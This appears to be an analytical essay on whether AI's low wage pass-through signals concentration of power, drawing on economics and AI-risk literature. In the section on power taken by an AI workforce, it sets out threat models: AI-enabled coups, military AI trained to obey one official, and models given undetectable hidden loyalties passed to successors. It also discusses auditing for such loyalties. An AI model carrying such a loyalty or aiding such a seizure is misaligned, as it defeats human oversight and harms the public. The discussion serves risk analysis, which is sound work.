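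Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) takes up an obvious objection, which is that people sometimes want a human being. A concert by human musicians is a different thing from a perfect robot performance. The essay uses this formula for how satisfied someone is:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human service. Machine-made goods can add at most 10 to utility and human service at most 1, so the preference for human service is mild. But if each person gets one unit of human service, that service accounts for 9% of spending when each person has one unit of machine-made goods, 52% when they have five and 99% when they have ten. The share rises because the price of machine-made goods falls faster than their quantity rises.

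Forethought still expects the labour share to fall towards zero, because land, minerals and newly invented products would be scarce as well as human service. Countries and companies might also spend without limit on armies, lawyers or advertising to outdo each other. People's time is limited too, so someone who can choose among astonishing machine-made experiences might turn down a mediocre human one even if it were free.

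The essay's most persuasive argument is about new products. In 1940, Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of American soda sales, and it now has less than a fifth, mainly because companies kept inventing alternatives. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses and cheese and spend the rest of their income on singers, but they spend it on cars and phones instead. Forethought also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer people in the United States spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that the labour share fell anyway as companies found new uses for capital.

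Some people might instead show off their wealth by paying for human service. Forethought replies that the rich can also compete by owning things, such as rocket companies, and that those who prefer to do so will end up with more of the wealth.

The history of soda may be a poor guide, since people don't care about Coca-Cola the way they care about each other, and the essay concedes that audiences still prefer to watch humans play chess. But whether people keep paying for human performers matters less to the speed of a takeoff than it seems. In one version of Forethought's model, machines build machines with no human help. If each could build one copy of itself a year, their number would double every year, even if people spent most of their income on musicians and footballers. A high labour share would then not indicate a slow takeoff. A low share need not indicate a fast one either, since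 it can result from weak competition.

### The football makers of Sialkot

Owners who expect to profit from a new machine still need their staff to use it. The best experiment on this took place in Sialkot, a Pakistani city where many firms make footballs. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a better way to cut the panels, which they describe in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2014). A traditional ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which workers stamp out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Hexagons fit together without gaps, but pentagons don't, so cutting pentagons always wastes some leather. The new die cut them in the tightest arrangement that mathematicians had found.

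The saving came to about 1% of production costs, or $1,377 a month for the average manufacturer, according to a press release on PR Newswire. That is a lot in a business with thin profit margins. The researchers gave the die to randomly selected firms, but after 15 months very few of them were using it.

Atkin and colleagues suspected that the employees were the reason. Firms usually paid their cutters and printers by the piece, so these workers gained nothing from saving leather. The new die also slowed them down, at least at first, which reduced their earnings. If a cutter earns $120 a month and loses 5% of it while learning, the cutter is $6 a month worse off, while the owner is $1,377 better off. Owners often asked their cutters whether the die was any good, and some cutters misled them.

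To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment among the firms that already had the die. In a random group of these firms, they offered one cutter and one printer a single payment of about a month's wages if they showed the owner that they could use the new technology. The cost was small compared with what a firm could save, yet it raised adoption significantly, as Atkin and colleagues report in the 2015 version of the paper. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, J-PAL's summary of the project, adds that adoption was not related to the ability of workers or managers, the size of the firm or the quality of its footballs.

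The payment may have worked both by giving workers a reason to cooperate and by letting owners see the die in use. Both fit the researchers' explanation, since workers who have nothing to gain from a machine are also unlikely to tell the owner that it works. It is harder to explain why owners hadn't offered such a cheap bonus themselves, though some may never have learned that the die was worth it. The experiment covered one trade in one city, and the second stage involved only the firms that had received the die, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

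Office workers can similarly hold back AI by resisting it, as Fahn and colleagues predict, or by using it in secret. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. The reasons probably include resistance and secrecy, but also the difficulty of changing how a company works.

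### Why research could speed up first

Workers who might lose from a new technology, like the cutters and printers, are much less of an obstacle in a company that builds AI, because its researchers own shares and its managers can check the logs instead of relying on those workers' word. A few thousand people in a handful of companies would be enough to speed up AI research, but speeding up the rest of the economy would take adoption by millions of firms, each with workers who might lose out.

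A takeoff could therefore be well under way in AI research before it much affected national income or the labour share. Cunningham and colleagues add a technical reason, which is that AI might get much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making training more efficient, without improving as much at messier work in the rest of the economy. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

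Slow adoption would still hold back research indirectly, because it would reduce the revenue that helps AI companies pay for computers, and investors might lose patience. People outside these companies can also refuse to cooperate. Cunningham and colleagues mention that local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Many of those opponents presumably expected little benefit from the projects.

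### Can computing power replace researchers?

If AI companies had millions of artificial researchers but no more computers for experiments, would research speed up? In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the two are easy to swap, companies should buy much more computing per employee when it gets cheaper relative to salaries.

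The companies did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. But the largest models also grew enormously over those years, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the models it is meant to improve. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments at that scale instead of total computing, the cost of each experiment had risen faster than salaries, and the estimate fell to about zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

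Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten, computing for experiments stays the same, and the two have equal weight in the CES formula. Research output then rises 4.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if it is zero.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always a third of the computing used to train models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two figures use different definitions, but they show how little outsiders know about research computing, which both estimates depend on.

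Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and computers. He finds that AI would have to become capable of more research tasks, or the tasks that only people can do would limit progress. At the same time, it would have to do each task with less computing, or the company would be spreading the same computers over more and more tasks. As in Korinek and Suh's model, a takeoff is possible with an elasticity between tasks below 1 (his is 0.61) if the human part of the work shrinks fast enough.

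Tadepalli calculates a return to research for each of the two conditions, and both returns have to be above 1. The return is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, meaning each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling it needs. When he allowed for uncertainty in the data, both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The model also covers only the computing that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the computing for experiments, which is what limits progress in Whitfill and Wu's second version.

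Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI research is to accelerating by itself. They measure AI's abilities with an index from Epoch AI and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for this to happen. In a survey that Anthropic published in April, its staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. The company's best models had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, so this comes to about 9% a point. At 15% a point, the same gain would have made researchers more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably exaggerated, but they also think the effect of each point is growing.

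Their method offers one direct link between the split and the speed of a takeoff, though inside AI companies rather than across the economy. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, then

gain in research effort per index point = value of better AI relative to more AI × share of the research budget spent on running AI

Estimates of the first factor on the right range from 0.15 to 0.3, so to reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI, and possibly all of it. For an OpenAI researcher who costs $8,000 a day and uses the median amount of AI, the AI would be 23% of their combined cost, and less with experiments included. The estimates of the first factor are old and rough, and AI's share of the budget can grow quickly. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold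 in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues could find almost no data on what any AI company spends on it.

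## Does a small share of the gains mean a loss of power?

The last step in the argument from pay to power is the claim that a larger share of income brings power. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe the outcome that worries people. AI helps one person or a small group gain power, they use it to disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Whether low pay today is an early sign of this depends on what gives ordinary people power.

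### Why states look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and governments and markets can't work without people. The paper suggests the second reason may matter more, although it is easy to overlook because it has held in every known society.

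A state depends on its people. Taxes on their work pay for most of what it does. Its police and soldiers come from the population and can refuse orders, and its officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. AI could eventually do all of this work, and the state would then have less reason to keep people content.

An invented example shows how this could affect schools. An extra year of schooling costs the state $10,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $40,000. If the state takes 30% of that in tax, it gets $12,000 back, so even a government that cared only about money would pay for the school. If AI can do most of what the pupil would have learned, and the rise in earnings shrinks to $10,000, the state gets back only $3,000, and the school stays open only if voters insist on it.

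In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that lives on oil money, known as a rentier state, has little to gain from educating its people. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to run it.

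In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine argues that people lose their leverage over governments once AI runs the economy and the army. Today a government has to listen when an important industry goes on strike or part of the army threatens a coup. Citizens can also argue that investing in them will make the country stronger in ten years. Without that leverage, a basic income, meaning a regular payment from the state to everyone, could keep people out of poverty, but they would depend on the goodwill of whoever paid it.

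Laine also thinks money will buy more power than it does now. Rich people often fail to get what they want because the best people are hard to identify and hire. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, was founded two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has been far more successful. If the best engineer were an AI that anyone could copy, this obstacle would disappear.

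Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may be unable to stop this even if they notice it, because each part of society puts pressure on the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on influencing politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Countries that keep people in charge may also fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues don't expect everyone to become poor. In a milder version, which they call relative disempowerment, people are comfortable and still vote, but the important decisions no longer depend on them.

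### What oil states show

Oil states provide the best evidence for this theory, and their record is mixed. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were desperately poor when their rulers took power in the 1970s. Deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people still live in abject poverty. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens, wrongly lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among the countries where most people live in abject poverty.

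Neither ruler needed much from his people economically, so economic need can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy off their people with public services. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a government with advanced AI, which could spot a revolt early and put it down with drones.

Democracy made a difference too. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but countries that were already quite democratic avoided the damage. Norway, the usual example, had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per citizen. Norway is an imperfect test for AI, though, because it still needs Norwegians to run the government, the army and the rest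 of the economy.

### Power taken by an AI workforce

Other researchers expect power to shift suddenly. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out in 2025 how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two other ways power could become concentrated. A company or country could become so rich that existing institutions no longer matter, or people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it.

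The coup argument starts from the fact that large projects need many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. A leader has to persuade these people, or at least avoid outraging them. A group with a large enough AI workforce could carry out such projects without their support.

Hadshar describes three ways to gain control of a military that relies on AI. The AI's developers could train it to obey one official instead of the law. A company, or someone inside it, could give a model a hidden loyalty that outsiders can't detect and that the model passes on to its successors. Or a group with very good hacking tools could take over the systems. The group might not need to control the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize a country when the others stood aside.

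Workers' pay can't be used to predict any of this. A country could pass on all of AI's gains to its workers and still let one official command all of its military drones, while another could let owners keep all the gains but require several people to approve each order to its drones. The employees who forced OpenAI's board to take back Sam Altman in 2023 were among the best-paid in the world, but they succeeded because the company couldn't run without them.

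AI could make coups easier or harder. Laine points out that fewer people would have to go along with an order, but that software can also enforce rules about who may give orders. He can't say which effect is larger. Mature democracies almost never have coups today. Hadshar adds that seizing one government is a long way from controlling the world.

A country or company could also gain power without force by growing richer than everyone else, though this would take longer. No country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income. If a country with a quarter grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would have half of the world's income after about five years and 99% after about 24. At the same rates, a company that started with 1% would take about 20 years to reach half. Hadshar notes many complications, above all that the leader would have to keep its monopoly on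 the best AI for all that time. This route to power depends on the leader's income compared with everyone else's, so workers inside the leading country or company could still get a generous share.

### Cheap models and scattered owners

*Gradual Empowerment?*, a post by the economist Tyler Cowen on Marginal Revolution, rejects the idea that people will gradually lose power to AI. Cowen asks when people were ever in control. He argues that a single person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, with or without AI, but that societies rarely unite against anyone except extreme criminals. He sees no reason why AIs would be better at uniting, since Chinese and American AIs are unlikely to work together, and rich people don't cooperate much across borders either. Because developers were copying the Chinese model DeepSeek very cheaply, he also expects many people to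 own AI and "checks and balances forever".

This is a good reply to anyone who expects AIs to plot against humanity, but Kulveit and colleagues explicitly describe a process that needs no plot. The argument also shifts from groups to individuals. One striking miner has never had much power, but miners striking together have sometimes had a lot, and automation threatens that joint power. Copying a model also doesn't give someone the computers to run millions of copies of it. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia accounted for 83% of the value of AI chips sold in early 2026.

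In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects that even when people no longer earn wages, the income from AI goes by default to the people who own the machines. If AIs somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it and give it to people. He doesn't see why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would compete so hard that they all lost control, at least if AI does what they ask. He guesses that such a loss of control is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. He also thinks a slow process would leave time to respond.

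Kulveit and colleagues would answer that politicians can keep formal control but lose real control when they rely on AI to write the laws and explain what they mean. Even if Davidson is right, most workers could still lose power. He agrees that states may lose interest in ordinary citizens and that power may pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. He disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mostly about whether that small group would then lose power too.

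Workers would be better protected if they owned much of the capital, but *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which Trammell wrote with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, shows that they are far from doing so. The essay measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. About 42% of Americans own no shares. Private companies, which small savers mostly can't invest in, held 19% of corporate capital at the latest count, up from 8% in 2000. If nearly all income came from capital, income would be at least as unequal as wealth is now, and so more unequal than in any country on record. The highest Gini coefficient recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

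Taxes could change this if governments tax capital income. A 30% tax on wages raises 18% of national income when labour's share is 60%, but only 3% when it is 10%. The same tax on capital income would raise 12% in the first case and 27% in the second. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a more general model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They find that once AI can do every essential task, only policies that share out the income from machines can reduce inequality for long, such as giving everyone a stake in capital or paying a basic income out of capital taxes.

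American politicians and executives have begun to propose such policies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Sovereign Wealth Fund Act that would require large AI companies to give up some of their stock once to start a public fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund paid for by technology firms, and OpenAI recently revived Sam Altman's idea of an American Equity Fund. Some countries have no large AI companies to tax, and Laine thinks that even the United States would find it hard to extend a basic income to foreigners.

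None of this guarantees that people will have power, even if they receive the money. Norwegians control their oil fund because they elect the government that runs it. If voters had no such control, a public fund would be an allowance that the government could stop.

### What elections can correct

In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), the political scientist Carles Boix argues that democracy lasts as long as people expect to do better by accepting elections they might lose than by supporting a dictatorship. Suppose a wealthy group has an income of 100, and an elected government would take 20 in extra taxes. Replacing that government with a dictatorship would cost the group 30 in soldiers, informers and lost trade, so it accepts elections. If inequality grows and voters raise the tax to 40, the dictatorship becomes cheaper. The same happens if the tax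 stays at 20 but AI cuts the cost of repression to 10.

Public accounts would clearly show the rise in the tax from 20 to 40, but not the fall in the cost of repression, which does just as much damage. Growth has the opposite effect, because richer people mind taxes less. The wealthy also have less to fear from elections if they can move their assets abroad, which is easier with software than with data centres.

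Boix thinks AI may well divide rich democracies, but that they can cope because politicians who want to win elections have to respond to people who are losing out. He is much more worried about poorer countries and weak democracies. History gives his view of rich democracies some support. He thinks the low pay of early factory workers made full democracy impossible, but most rich countries became democracies later. The United States also kept holding elections after typical pay fell behind productivity in the 1970s. However, elections alone don't show how much influence voters had, and employers still needed workers in both periods.

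Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI’s economic peril to democracy*, argue that AI-driven inequality could endanger democracy through the influence of wealthy elites and the discontent of everyone else. Reforms that include more people could reduce both dangers, and stronger democracy could then reduce inequality. Inequality and weaker democracy could also reinforce each other. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) points out that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in capturing their regulators.

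The disagreement is mainly about whether elections would still work when governments no longer need workers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, takes the optimistic view that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. The LessWrong post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* presents the pessimistic view that well-meaning people pursuing ordinary business goals could concentrate power before politics caught up. No country has been through this, so neither view has been tested. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a reasonable standard for both sides. To show that most people have lost power for good, one has to show that power has become concentrated and explain why the usual ways of correcting that would fail.

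### If workers get little while employers need them

The best argument for treating today's pay as a warning is that workers get little of the gains even while employers need them, so they should get even less when employers no longer need them.

For wages, this reasoning is sound. The worker in the bargaining example could earn 60 elsewhere, and their pay fell from 72 to 66 once AI alone could earn the firm 30 in the job. If AI could earn 50, pay would be 62. Once AI can earn 60 on its own, the firm no longer gains anything by employing the worker, and the pay stops. Meanwhile, the firm's income rises from 48 to 60. Someone who gets only a fifth of the surplus today has no reason to expect more as the surplus shrinks.

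The inference from wages to power is much weaker, for three reasons. First, wages usually lag behind a new technology initially, even when they later catch up. British cotton workers waited decades for that to happen. Periods when workers share well in the gains can also end, as one did in the United States in the 1970s. So the first two or three years of AI at work are a poor guide to the next thirty.

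The second is that workers can be underpaid and still be needed. Suppose the extra schooling makes a worker produce $40,000 more, but the employer keeps all of it. The state can still tax that profit, and at a 30% rate it gets the same $12,000 as before, so it still has a reason to pay for the school. Low-paid workers can also still stop working. Armies have often paid conscripts next to nothing, but could not have fought without them.

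High pay doesn't protect workers once employers can manage without them. In Colliard and Zhao's model of finance, pay rises until the machine can work alone, so wage data would look reassuring until then.

Third, income and power do not always go together. Omanis became much healthier and better off under a sultan they had not elected. Pensioners earn no wages, but politicians in most democracies are careful not to upset them. Anthropic's founders can give away most of their shares and keep control, and a café chain's managers can lose the authority to make decisions without losing pay.

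### What low pay does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much low pay should change someone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will leave power in a few hands. They expect workers to get little of the gains in the first years in 90% of the futures where that happens. But they also expect it in 75% of the futures where it doesn't, because wages nearly always adjust slowly. After seeing low pass-through, their estimate should be

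(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.75) = 0.27 ÷ 0.795 = 34%

So a finding that might sound alarming moves the estimate by only four points, because the shift depends on the ratio of 90% to 75%, which is 1.2. The 90% figure hardly matters on its own, since evidence that is likely in every future does little to distinguish between them.

These numbers are invented, and people can reasonably disagree about the 75%. Someone who thinks a healthy economy shares its gains quickly might put it at 50%, which would raise the answer to 44%. But 50% seems too low, given how long earlier workers waited. The evidence is also less clear than "low pass-through" suggests, because the Danish payroll records are consistent with either a small raise or none. If a study like that would find no effect in 95% of the bad futures and 90% of the others, its result raises the probability of a bad future only from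 30% to 31%.

Collecting more studies of the same kind would help less than it seems, because their findings wouldn't be independent. Five studies of office workers between 2023 and 2026 would all reflect the same slow pay negotiations and the same early tools. Five independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise a probability of 30% to 52%, but these five would raise it by less.

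High pass-through would have been stronger evidence. Under the same assumptions, it would happen in 10% of the bad futures and 25% of the others, so seeing it would have lowered the estimate of a bad future from 30% to 15%. That would have been modestly reassuring about power, but its absence is only slightly worrying. Even the reassurance would apply mainly to a gradual loss of power. Someone might well think low pay is equally likely whether or not a coup is coming, in which case pay should not change their estimate of a coup at all.

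### Better signs than pay

A useful sign is one that is common in futures where power becomes concentrated and rare in the others. If a sign had a 60% chance of appearing in the first kind of future and a 10% chance in the second, seeing it would raise the estimated chance of concentration from 30% to 72%. The table lists some candidates.

| What to watch | If power is becoming concentrated | If it is not |
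|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the government | A few AI companies provide most of the revenue | Many workers and firms still do |
| Spending on people whose work has lost its value | Schools and benefits shrink although revenue grows | Spending keeps up with revenue |
| Strikes and refusals to work | Output hardly falls, and nobody negotiates | Employers and governments still make concessions |
| Access to the best AI | The gap between internal and public models widens | Rivals and the public catch up within months |
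| Control of computing power | One or two companies or states gain a growing share | More suppliers and countries gain a share |
| Orders to military AI | One person can give them, and nobody can stop them | Several people must agree, and others can check |

The first sign comes from Drago and Laine. Taxes on company profits made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to provide a share closer to oil's, governments would depend much less on their people. But Norway shows that a high share alone doesn't settle the outcome, so the second row matters more than the first. A government that keeps spending on people whose work it no longer needs has some reason other than money for doing so.

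Strikes are probably the best test of whether workers are underpaid or unnecessary. Researchers could start now by comparing how much output firms lose to strikes before and after adopting AI. Workers whose pay stayed low would still have leverage if their strikes reduced output as much as before. If strikes stopped reducing output while pay held up, that would be a worse sign than any current wage figure.

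Computing power is already in few hands, but that doesn't show whether it is becoming more concentrated. Today's concentration could be a temporary stage in building a new industry. A rising share for the leaders over several years, while rivals spend heavily to catch up, would be much stronger evidence of lasting concentration.

The sixth sign bears most directly on a coup and is the hardest to see. Governments keep their military command systems secret, and an AI model's hidden loyalty would be useful only if it went unnoticed. Hadshar suggests auditing models for such loyalties, publishing how companies and governments use their AI, and protecting whistleblowers. Even a clean audit would provide limited reassurance. If there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden loyalty, and an audit would find half of such loyalties, a clean audit lowers the chance only to about 5%.
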